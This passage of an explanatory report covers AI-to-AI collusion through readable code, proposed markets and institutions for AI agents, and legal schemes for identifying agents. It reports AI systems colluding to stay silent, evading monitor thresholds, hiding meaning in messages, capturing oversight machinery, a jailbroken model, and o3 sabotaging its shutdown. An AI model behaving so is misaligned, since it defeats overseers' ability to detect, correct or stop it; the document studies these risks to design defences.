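Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single round, with no outside authority to punish defection. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. Tennenholtz extends the method to other games and any number of players. Each program checks all the others, and if one is different, the rest act to minimize that player's payoff. In principle, twenty AI systems could commit to silence this way.

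An extra space in one program is enough to break the exact-copy rule. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each values a dollar spent fighting climate change at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Each fund does better by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other does. But if both do so, each gets 30,000 units, whereas each would get 40,000 if both spent their money on fighting climate change. If AI systems run the funds, they may need different code for different towns, and the exact-copy rule would then make them defect.

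Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, remove the need for identical code with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician M. H. Löb. If a formal system of arithmetic can prove, for some statement S, that "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can also prove S.

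Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true. For the same reason, if A is provable, B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would also yield a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
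5. Each program finds the proof, provided that it searches far enough, and both cooperate.

The proof holds even for programs written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its logic proves only true statements. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

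*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but the 1% chance at every level eventually stops the chain, and both cooperate.

This makes collusion a more serious worry. A person has no source code to show, so FairBot would find no proof that the person will cooperate and would defect. But AI systems that could read one another's code might trust each other completely. Miller, Duettmann and Peterson, who want to use such agents to carry out agreements between people, warn that AIs might use the same ability to cooperate better than people can.

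### Can real AI systems verify one another?

For this to work, each side must see the other's code, know that the other will run that code, and be able to work out what it will do. Barasz and colleagues say that their assumption of a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and that the necessary computations might be intractably long.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to prove how an opponent's program will behave if the opponent was free to write any program. In a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. A trained network is even harder to check, because an AI that could read every number in it might still be unable to tell when the network would betray an ally.

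But a system may not need proof if it can make a good enough guess. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict whether each of 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Current models are much stronger, but these programs were far simpler than a trained network, and nobody had written them to deceive a reader. Each conspirator in the grid example would need more than 95% confidence in each of nineteen partners that might be hiding their intentions.

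Agents can avoid part of the problem by putting a deal into a short program. For instance, two agents could exchange research data through code that releases each side's files once the other's arrive. A conspiracy against people would be much harder to write as a program, because it would involve many different acts over a long period. The agents would also need a machine that both trust to run the program, and the people who own the machine could read it.

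AI systems that can read one another's strategies can also exclude parties that pose no threat. Glass had nine strategies, written in plain language, play against one another and themselves. In each pairing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided whether the first player would share a sum equally or keep it all. Strategies that shared selectively did best. Always sharing came eighth, because four of the nine strategies kept the whole sum when playing against it, and always keeping everything came last. The model was applying strategies it was given, so the result does not show that AIs would form a bloc on their own. But people who deal generously with every AI could end up in the same position as the player who always shares.

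### How many independent systems are there?

Agents may cooperate without verifying anything. They tended to do so in both games studied in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), one of which modelled market competition. Copies of one model may also act on the argument that near-copies should cooperate even in a game played only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that some learning methods produce agents that behave this way and others don't. No one yet knows whether agents can be built to cooperate with near-copies in complex, realistic situations.

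Similar systems are weaker checks on one another, even without collusion, because copies are likely to miss the same flaws. The 12% chance of silence in the grid example assumed twenty independent critics. If the twenty are copies of four models, and copies of a model always act alike, the government in effect has only four critics, and the chance rises to 66%. If all twenty are copies of one model, it rises to 90%.

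Giving the copies different roles and information should help somewhat. A copy told to find flaws will often notice things that the copy proposing the plan missed. But instructions may not remove a blind spot or a hidden goal that the model acquired in training, and agents on one model can be very similar, as when 18 of them chose the same branch name.

Critics from several developers should be more independent than critics from one, though it is unclear by how much, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Some theorists also expect very capable agents to converge on the same knowledge and ways of deciding, which would make them effectively one agent, whoever built them. Drexler expects systems built for separate tasks to stay different. However, customers mostly want whichever model is best, and the cost of training limits how many developers can compete to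 supply it. A government that wants independent critics may have to pay for models to be trained on different data and rewarded for finding fault with the leading ones.

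## The case for building markets and institutions for AI agents

A government that pays for independent critics decides who takes part and what earns a reward, so it no longer relies on rivalry alone. Supporters of purpose-built institutions want people to make such decisions for AI agents in general. An *institution* here is a lasting set of rules, with ways to monitor and enforce them, that shapes how members of a population deal with one another.

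In their Noema magazine essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep going and bring home the only catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Well-behaved AI agents could lose out in the same way whenever they meet agents with different values, because no institution penalises those agents. Bariach and Law therefore want people to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

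Human markets depend on laws, ways to identify people, and records of conduct, and AI agents have very little of this so far. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a sale relies on property and contract law, and that a court has to know who the parties are. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to tax people, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or go to court over a contract. Merchants also kept records of one another's conduct long before modern regulators existed.

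Without such rules, a market of AI agents could fail even at setting prices. Hadfield and Koh note that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and so cancel out. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each misjudge what a bicycle is worth to their user by about €10. If the errors are independent, with some too high and some too low, the average is off by only about 10 cents, but if the agents are copies of one model and all make the same error, it is off by the full €10.

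Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can perfectly distinguish sound machines from "mutants" that multiply faster, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is simple and the result extreme, but it gives a reason to inspect and certify agents before they trade.

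### Patchwork AGI

Google DeepMind researchers have developed this view in the most detail. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general capability may first appear in a network of agents that individually lack it, rather than in a single system that its developer can test before release. They call this *patchwork AGI*.

Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. One agent plans the work and asks a second to find company filings and market news. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, the fourth runs code to look for trends, and the first puts the results together.

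Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will send routine work to cheaper, specialised agents. Common communication standards already make it easier for agents to find one another and share tools. Drexler's services could also add up to general capability, but he imagined developers testing them piece by piece. Patchwork AGI could arrive without anyone intending it, perhaps suddenly, when someone introduces a better way of dividing up tasks.

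A patchwork AGI could also go unnoticed, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve, across many fields. Some members might be human. If agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, the group would still count as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI.

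The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interview in *Q&A*, helped develop the view that companies and states are best understood as agents with goals.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they propose four layers.

**Market design** sets the rules and prices for dealings between agents. If an agent adds text that is 95% redundant to a shared database, searches become slower and less accurate for everyone else, so the agent is charged a high fee. The fee for adding new, verifiable information is low. Another tool is a *circuit breaker*, which slows or stops trading when, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumps. It might first raise fees for a few very active agents and later pause all non-essential activity.

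For high-stakes jobs, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Suppose an agent can gain 100 by cheating and the overseer catches half of all cheats. The bond must exceed 200 to make cheating unprofitable. If the overseer wrongly punishes 1% of honest agents, a bond of 200 costs them 2 per job on average. Whoever put up the money pays the penalty, so they can't avoid it by deleting the agent.

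**Baseline agent safety** covers the requirements each agent must meet before it may enter the market. Authorised overseers must be able to stop the agent and any work it has passed to others. If the bicycle distributor's buying agent has asked forty other agents to collect quotes, switching it off leaves those forty running unless the market keeps track of them. Each agent works inside its own restricted environment, and its actions reach the market only after local safety checks. Agents must also resist hostile instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page. One existing system, CaMeL, controls where data may flow, so even an agent that follows such a command cannot send data where it isn't allowed.

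**Monitoring and oversight** deal with problems that the rule-makers did not foresee. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so monitors would vary the limits and keep them secret. They would also map which agents deal with which, to find any tightly connected group that might be becoming an "intelligence core". After an accident, investigators would use standardised logs to trace the harm back through a chain of agents.

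Regulation adds authority from outside the market. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls, which would keep uncovered agents out of any market that required insurance. Governments could limit how much computing power one owner or group of agents may accumulate, and agree on common international standards.

Four layers help most if they fail for different reasons. In an invented example, each layer independently misses 20% of dangerous events, so all four miss only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But several of these safeguards rely on the same directory of agents and the same logs. If the example also includes a 2% chance that an attacker controls them and thereby defeats every layer, the overall failure rate rises to about 2.2%. When the separate defences are good, most of the remaining risk comes from what they share.

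Tomašev and colleagues think that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because the agents interact in the open while a single system reasons internally. This helps where agents exchange payments or files, but less where they can hide meaning in ordinary messages, as in the experiment with the weather and Microsoft's shares, because a log records a message but not its hidden meaning. Many of the proposed safeguards still need to be developed.

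### Sandbox economies

The market in this scheme is a *sandbox economy*. As the name suggests, its proponents want a market for AI agents whose connection to the human economy is deliberately limited. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), uses the term more broadly, for any set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. It classifies such markets by whether people planned them and how easily money, goods and problems can pass between them and the human economy.

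| | Mostly closed border | Open border |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate origin** | A test market where agents trade without real money | A marketplace for registered agents, with few limits on dealings outside it |
| **Spontaneous origin** | Agents that trade mainly with one another because dealing with people is awkward | Agents that simply buy and sell in the human economy |

*Virtual Agent Economies* argues that, by default, the world is heading for an economy of AI agents that emerges without deliberate design and is highly open to the human economy. A completely closed agent market would be useless because its results could never reach anyone, so the practical choice is how open to make it. No company can make that choice alone, because if one marketplace limits transfers, its customers' agents can still pay one another elsewhere.

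The main reason for a border is the speed at which markets can crash. In the 2010 "flash crash", about $1 trillion of value disappeared in 15 minutes, and Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably made it worse. A separate currency for agents could slow the spread of such a crash. If people can convert at most 1% of that currency into euros per hour, they can convert only about 0.25% during a 15-minute panic. But holders of the currency may still lose money.

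*Virtual Agent Economies* gives the example of two people, here called Ana and Ben, whose agents are trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. Here is how that could go, with invented prices and some of the paper's other proposals added.

1. Ana and Ben each receive 1,000 credits of agent currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed auctions with equal budgets, after which nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.
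2. The agent selling the room shows a *verifiable credential*, a signed digital statement from a marketplace that it has completed earlier bookings. The buyers' agents check the signature and decide whether they trust that marketplace.
3. Ben's agent proves that it has enough credits without revealing its whole budget. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. The others therefore can't charge Ben whatever he can afford.
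4. Ana would give up the room for anything above 60 credits, and Ben would pay up to 90 for her to do so. Their agents agree on 75, which leaves each user better off by 15.
5. An automated overseer checks the deal and records it in a log that nobody can secretly change. If it suspects fraud, a second automated system can freeze the payment and collect evidence. Human experts see only the hardest or most serious cases.
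6. The hotel wants euros, so Ben's payment for the room crosses the border into the human economy. Ana's agent keeps its 75 credits for a request that matters more to her.

Even when budgets are equal, more capable agents negotiate better deals, according to early studies cited in *Virtual Agent Economies*. If Ben's agent had talked the price down to 62, Ben would have gained 28 and Ana only 2, and such differences add up over thousands of deals. Equal budgets also encourage people to invent extra users, so the paper proposes requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan.

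### From shared fisheries to AI agents

Markets are only one kind of institution. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can sustain cooperation in looking after resources that everyone can use and nobody has to maintain. They do so through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and conflict resolution. In a lake fishery, such rules would settle who may fish, who counts the catch, what happens to someone who takes too much, and who resolves the dispute if that person denies it. Törnberg (2026) builds on Ostrom's finding in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*.

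Ostrom also separated everyday rules, such as a catch limit, from rules about who may change the limit and rules about who decides that. Törnberg wants people to keep control of the highest level of rules, where a group's purposes and acceptable risks are decided, and to leave many everyday decisions to the agents.

AI agents have shared resources too. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, lists open-source code, public databases and computing power. Ostrom's work inspired the GovSim tests, in which language models often exhausted a shared resource.

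Cooperation alone does not stop a group from making mistakes, so Törnberg adds ideas from social epistemology, the study of how groups arrive at knowledge, and from research on organisations. He proposes seven principles and applies each to scientific publishing by AI agents.

| Principle | Problem | Possible rule for a journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Some agents benefit without contributing | Operators must review others' papers to publish their own |
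| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors may be biased or favour certain operators | Editors earn their role through good decisions, and authors can appeal to someone independent |
| Functional differentiation | One decision has to serve two purposes | Reviewers decide whether a finding is sound, and its importance affects only how much attention it gets |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Agents on the same model share errors | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their views before seeing the others' |
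| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Agents quickly build on a false result | Replications and challenges earn rewards, and corrections link to later papers that relied on the result |
| Human direction and delegated autonomy | A capable group may pursue the wrong goals | People choose the research goals, and agents choose the methods |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | Agents find ways around the rules | People test different rules and revise them |

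Under the first principle, operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend them to submit papers. If a paper needs three reviews, its operator must supply three in return. If another agent has to check each review, the operator must supply six pieces of work. The amount of checking therefore grows with the number of papers, which matters when agents can write papers far faster than people can read them.

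But an operator running a thousand instances of an AI agent could produce a thousand superficial reviews in minutes, and two operators could agree to praise each other's work. Törnberg recognises both dangers and suggests reviewing the reviews, which works only if somebody can recognise a good review. AI agents may not yet be reliable at this. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same weakness would affect the AI overseers that decide when an agent loses its bond.

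Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents, which applies the first five principles. It holds operators responsible for their agents and records which model produced each contribution. Its rules are machine-readable, and a public log records what everyone has done. Törnberg offers the journal as an illustration and does not report whether its rules improve research.

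He does propose a way to find out. Researchers could give the same models, tasks and resources to several groups of agents and change only the rules, for example by making reviewing compulsory in one group and voluntary in another. They could plant errors in papers to see which group finds more of them, and separately check whether the agents stick to their authorised goals. Such comparisons are nearly impossible with human societies, which differ in many ways at once. (Törnberg cites one early test of public rules against collusion, in a simulated market.)

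Agents also make their own rules. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, they developed shared conventions and divided up the work without anyone planning it. Törnberg concludes that designers must study how such habits interact with the official rules.

### Reputation without a lasting identity

Sanctions and reputations work only if they stay attached to someone. A cryptographic key can show that two messages come from whoever controls the key, but not that the same model with the same instructions wrote both. An operator could build a good record with a careful agent and then switch to a cheaper agent under the same key.

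Records may also be for sale. Suppose a good record earns a seller an extra 10 credits a week and takes a newcomer 30 weeks to build. A seller who cheats a customer out of 200 credits then loses about 300 credits in future business, so cheating is unprofitable. But if the seller can replace the damaged record by buying another agent's for 80 credits, cheating yields a profit of 120 credits.

Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Pei's result that, in communities whose members can manipulate their own records, cooperation always breaks down if members live a long time but can sometimes survive if they live for a medium length of time. Permanent identities therefore aren't enough if agents can alter their histories. It also isn't obvious that records should last forever. A permanent ban may be too harsh for an accidental breach, and very long records can drive customers towards a few established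 agents.

Both Törnberg and the DeepMind researchers would tie agents to the people or companies behind them. This solves much of the problem, since a company is harder to replace than an agent instance. But the market then depends on law, because a dishonest operator may be able to abandon one company and set up another.

### Capturing the monitors

Someone has to run the directory of agents, the logs and the circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could seize this machinery and disable it or use it as a weapon. The same risk, on a larger scale, is the main objection to a single controller. Several independent overseers would help, but human overseers might still be unable to check so many transactions, and agents might manipulate them.

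The two proposals also conflict over secrecy. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the monitors' limits and methods so that agents can't evade them, whereas Törnberg wants decisions and the reasons for them to be open to challenge. If a monitor freezes an honest seller's account under a secret rule, the seller has little basis for an appeal. One compromise would be to publish the rules, keep the exact limits secret, and let an independent appeals body see everything, though that body would then also become a target for capture.

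A market can also have many monitors but nobody to settle disputes between them. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks the likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to resolve conflicts across platforms. He would prefer to divide powers among different institutions. For instance, if the distributor's agent and the brake manufacturer's agent work on rival platforms, a third body would need the power to make both platforms comply.

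### Business that moves elsewhere

Safety checks add expense and delay, so agents that run them may lose customers to agents that don't. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certificates will let safer agents charge more. Whether this works depends on who bears the risk. Suppose checks raise an agent's price from 10 to 12 and reduce the chance of a mistake costing 100 from 5% to 1%. A customer who would bear the loss pays 2 more but loses 4 less on average. If the loss would fall on strangers, the customer has no financial reason to choose the safer agent.

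Taxes or compulsory insurance could make customers pay for harm to strangers, but they also give customers a reason to use a market without them. A well-run agent market could still attract honest traders, because others are more willing to sign contracts with a party they can sue. Companies register with a state partly for this reason. Agents that steal or fix prices gain nothing from access to courts, so the most dangerous activity is also the most likely to move to a market with fewer rules.

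*Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Such a ban would cut a lawless market off from most legitimate customers if enough countries enforced it. Supporters of institutions therefore still need some authority to control access to the legal market, even if no central authority runs that market.

### How patchy are single models now?

*Distributional AGI Safety* argued that no single model came close to having all of a person's skills, and that most could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. METR measures this limit by a model's *time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that the model completes about half the time.

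The three-hour limit is out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, though the estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

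These figures are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Dividing a 40-hour week by 2.3 still gives about 17 hours, nearly six times the old limit.

The claim that abilities are uneven has held up better. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models are much stronger where a computer can check the answer than where success depends on judgment. But combining models won't fill that gap if all the leading ones have the same weakness, because a patchwork needs members that are good at different things.

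Cost is still a reason for businesses to use many specialised agents, but general capability now seems less likely to depend on them. One company directed the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, with no market between them. Tomašev and colleagues allowed for closely cooperating copies of one model, but their market rules apply mainly to agents that trade, and a company can run thousands of agents internally without any transactions. For such groups, the remaining safeguards are those on the agents themselves, the company's own monitoring, and the company's legal obligations.

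## The case for making a person or company answer for every AI agent

A legal obligation does little if nobody can tell who has broken it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect courts to face this problem constantly once agents from many companies work together. Before a court can decide who should pay for some harm, it has to determine which AI caused it.

The law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant, a version of Claude, offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model, and sends a group of small, cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. These agents consult a mapping service called MeshBoost, which has its own AIs. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because the household's network has been using a defence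 contractor's network, after some agent logged in with a default password.

By then, the Qwen agents no longer exist. According to the records, "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running that agent. If the contractor has spent $50,000 securing its network again, it is far from clear whom it should sue.

### Thin and thick identification

*Thin identification* ties each AI action to a human principal. Here the contractor could use it to find out whose agent the mysterious Claude was, which the name in the records doesn't show. In one version of the story, the culprit is a user who got an OpenAI model to ignore its safety rules and told it to take over home networks. That model's Qwen helpers then laid a trap for an innocent Claude. Banks face a similar task when they check customers' identities, but starting a new AI instance is far easier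 than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company. Even careful users have some reason to keep their agents hard to trace, because any of them might be liable one day.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identification will not be enough. If a Walmart employee murders someone, a court can punish the employee, and it can also hold Walmart liable if a manager ordered the crime or ignored obvious warnings. A legal system that could punish only Walmart would miss the one person who knew of the plan and could easily have stopped it. AI agents also make many decisions that no human reviews, and a principal who reviewed them all would gain little from having an agent. They therefore think the law should be able to penalise the AI itself, for instance by taking money it needs for its task. This would work if the AI changes course when one way of reaching its goal becomes more expensive, even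 if it is not conscious and does not fear punishment.

*Thick identification* tells lasting AI agents apart from one another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. This is difficult because the lines between agents have to follow their goals. Arbel and colleagues explain this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed for whatever either twin does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishment never deters Betty. If instead both are happy as long as one of them prospers, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can take them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

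The seventeen Claudes could be like either pair. If their only goal is a faster connection for the user, deleting one copy is no penalty, because the others will keep pursuing that goal. If each copy's goal is to complete its own task, they are seventeen agents. Researchers can't yet identify such goals by examining a model's internals, and two copies may behave alike for different reasons.

Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to the loss of one copy than to the loss of all of them. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when Palisade told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again.

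### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, to provide both kinds of identification.

1. **Humans own it.** They register the company and disclose that they are its owners. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only when it enters the public record.
2. **AIs run it.** The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Any AI with this key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
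3. **The manager delegates.** It issues limited keys, called tokens, to other AIs. In the household example, one copy might be able to look at network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. The manager can cancel a token without affecting the rest.
4. **The company holds the property.** This includes money, stock, licences and, most importantly, the computing power that its agents run on. The individual AIs own nothing in law.
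5. **Victims sue the company by name.** Any act that carries its key or one of its tokens counts as the company's own, so it can't argue that some subagent exceeded its instructions. If it loses, it pays from its own property, and its agents have less to work with.
6. **The owners normally risk only what they have invested.** A court can make them pay more if they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud, or ordered the harmful act.

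The last rule gives owners a reason to take risks at other people's expense. Suppose a job earns the owner $3,000 but has a 10% chance of causing a $50,000 loss like the contractor's. The expected damage is $5,000, so the job does more harm than good. But an owner who has put only $10,000 into the company loses $1,000 on average, and still comes out $2,000 ahead. The owner would expect to lose money on the job only with a stake of more than $30,000.

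Compulsory insurance or a minimum capital requirement would reduce the problem. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would attract people to the new legal form, but they would accept stricter rules, including unlimited liability, if experience showed they were needed.

### Would AIs sort themselves into stable companies?

An A-corp provides thick identification only if the AIs inside it act as one agent. No official would check this, but Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs to act as one anyway because they need resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals.

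Suppose one Claude has to book its user a flight to Istanbul and holds an A-corp's master key. A second Claude, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, offers to help. If the first shares the master key, the second may spend all the money on the wrong flight, and the first will have no legal remedy. The first might instead let the second compare fares for the ride to the airport, and give it more freedom as it proves reliable.

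Some managers will misjudge their partners, and rival agents will then race to spend the company's money until it can no longer pay for the computing they run on. Over time, the surviving companies should be those whose most powerful AIs share a goal. Such a company would try to avoid having to pay damages, even if none of its AIs cared about the law, because paying them would leave less money for that goal.

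This argument gives a reason to expect the agents within a company to share a goal, but agents in other companies may share that goal too. A manager has to keep out agents with different goals, but it doesn't have to bring in every agent that shares its own. Five hundred A-corps with different owners could all run on one model, whose copies might care about the same outcome wherever they work. Taking one company's money would then penalize some copies while others with the same goal prospered.

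Limited liability even rewards a group of AIs for splitting up, since each small company risks only its own funds. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding companies costs money, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. But human owners do split businesses for this reason. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a man allegedly ran his taxis through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable. AIs could do the paperwork for such a scheme very cheaply.

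Selection also doesn't reliably favour companies that behave well. Companies survive if they stay solvent, and they can do that by causing harm that nobody traces. A fine may not even affect the goal that led to the harm. If an AI manager secretly wants something unrelated to the business, it loses little when profits fall, because those profits go to the human owner. Arbel and colleagues recognise that owners won't naturally want to pay for an AI's private aims, though they suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AIs spend a share of the profits as a kind of salary.

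An online simulation, built to convince sceptics, subjects language models to changing legal penalties. It can show that models respond to penalties, but the sorting claim needs a different test. Researchers could give AI managers real budgets, offer them helpers with known and conflicting goals, and see which helpers they give the keys to. The test would also have to check whether managers with the same goal merge their companies or keep them apart. Even if the sorting failed, a victim could still trace an A-corp to a human owner, so the case for thin identification doesn't depend on sorting.

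### Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. Among other changes, it would allow companies run by AI agents. President Javier Milei defended the idea in the *Financial Times* on 4 June as part of a plan that also included unregulated AI and competitive taxes, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These "non-human corporations" could have human shareholders but would not need them. BusinessDay points out that the bill would legally recognize a company that an AI may run, but not the AI itself.

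Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, presented two versions to a Senate committee in June. Convergencia Latina reports that one is an ordinary corporation managed by software or robots. The other is a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), managed by an AI and able to hire people for particular tasks. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reported that Sturzenegger saw no reason to expect such companies to be less safe than others. "Will this work? We don't know," he told the committee, though he thought it well worth trying. The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*.

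The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked Milei's article within days, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer him in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, where they also criticise the bill. Its Article 14 requires an automated company to declare its automation in its charter, put "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its assets for harm that its agents cause. The three object that the bill has no registry of digital keys and does not require the real owners to identify themselves, so a victim may never find out which company's agents were responsible.

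*How to Count AIs* argues that AI agents will enter the economy with or without legal personhood, and that registration, disclosure and credentials that the state can cancel would turn personhood into a means of control. This answers the worry about anonymous companies better than the worry about power, because a company whose owners everybody knows can still buy up land or pay for political campaigns. To limit that power, the paper relies on voters, who could tax A-corps or keep AIs out of critical sectors.

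Even the original bill required a human to be liable for the company's debts (The Next Web, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, 2026). After the bill had stalled, the governing party revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). The party's Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, then announced a major change that would require the management of an automated company to include a responsible human or legal person able to control its systems (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). On 20 August, the bill was still in committee, with several more weeks of debate expected.

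The change would rule out a company with no human involvement, according to El Día. But a "legal person" can be another company, so the law's wording would also have to prevent one automated company from taking responsibility for another.

### Does a legal person need a human representative?

The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime. In a July 2026 paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes a different objection, that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents.

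Making an AI agent a legal person is not sufficient, because non-human legal persons have always acted through people. For two thousand years, the law has given legal standing to non-human entities, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. An idol may own a temple's land, but a human manager looks after that land and appears in court. The authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace such officeholders. An AI agent, however, can act without any legal standing, and there may be no human in the responsible role. Legal personhood would give the court a name, but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the activity.

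To show that personhood is not necessary either, Rajagopalan separates three situations:

- One firm both builds and deploys the agent.
- The developer and the deployer are different firms, and both are known.
- Nobody can identify a developer or a deployer.

She then applies five kinds of liability to each: agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail when nobody can identify the firms, because there is no one to hold responsible, and granting the agent personhood does not change that.

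Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. Her scheme has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and suspension. These can work without legal personhood. For example, an aircraft has a registration number and an insurer, and the authorities can ground it without anyone needing to sue the aircraft itself.

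Her criticism applies more to Argentina's first draft than to the A-corp, which has assets, known owners and a credential that the state can cancel. Both schemes need a registry and a way to trace actions. They differ mainly over whether a human must hold a responsible post or humans need only own the company. An A-corp's owner may know nothing about the decision that caused the harm and may have no useful answers for a court.

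A human officeholder could be just as ignorant. Somebody who nominally supervises a thousand agents can't follow most of what they do, and as Arbel and colleagues argue, punishing a person who could not have prevented the harm deters nothing. But an officeholder with the power to suspend the agents can at least limit the damage. Penalties aimed at the AI work only if its goals line up with the company's boundaries, and nobody has shown that they do. Until someone does, requiring a human with real power to stop the agents seems safer.

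### Identifiers and registries

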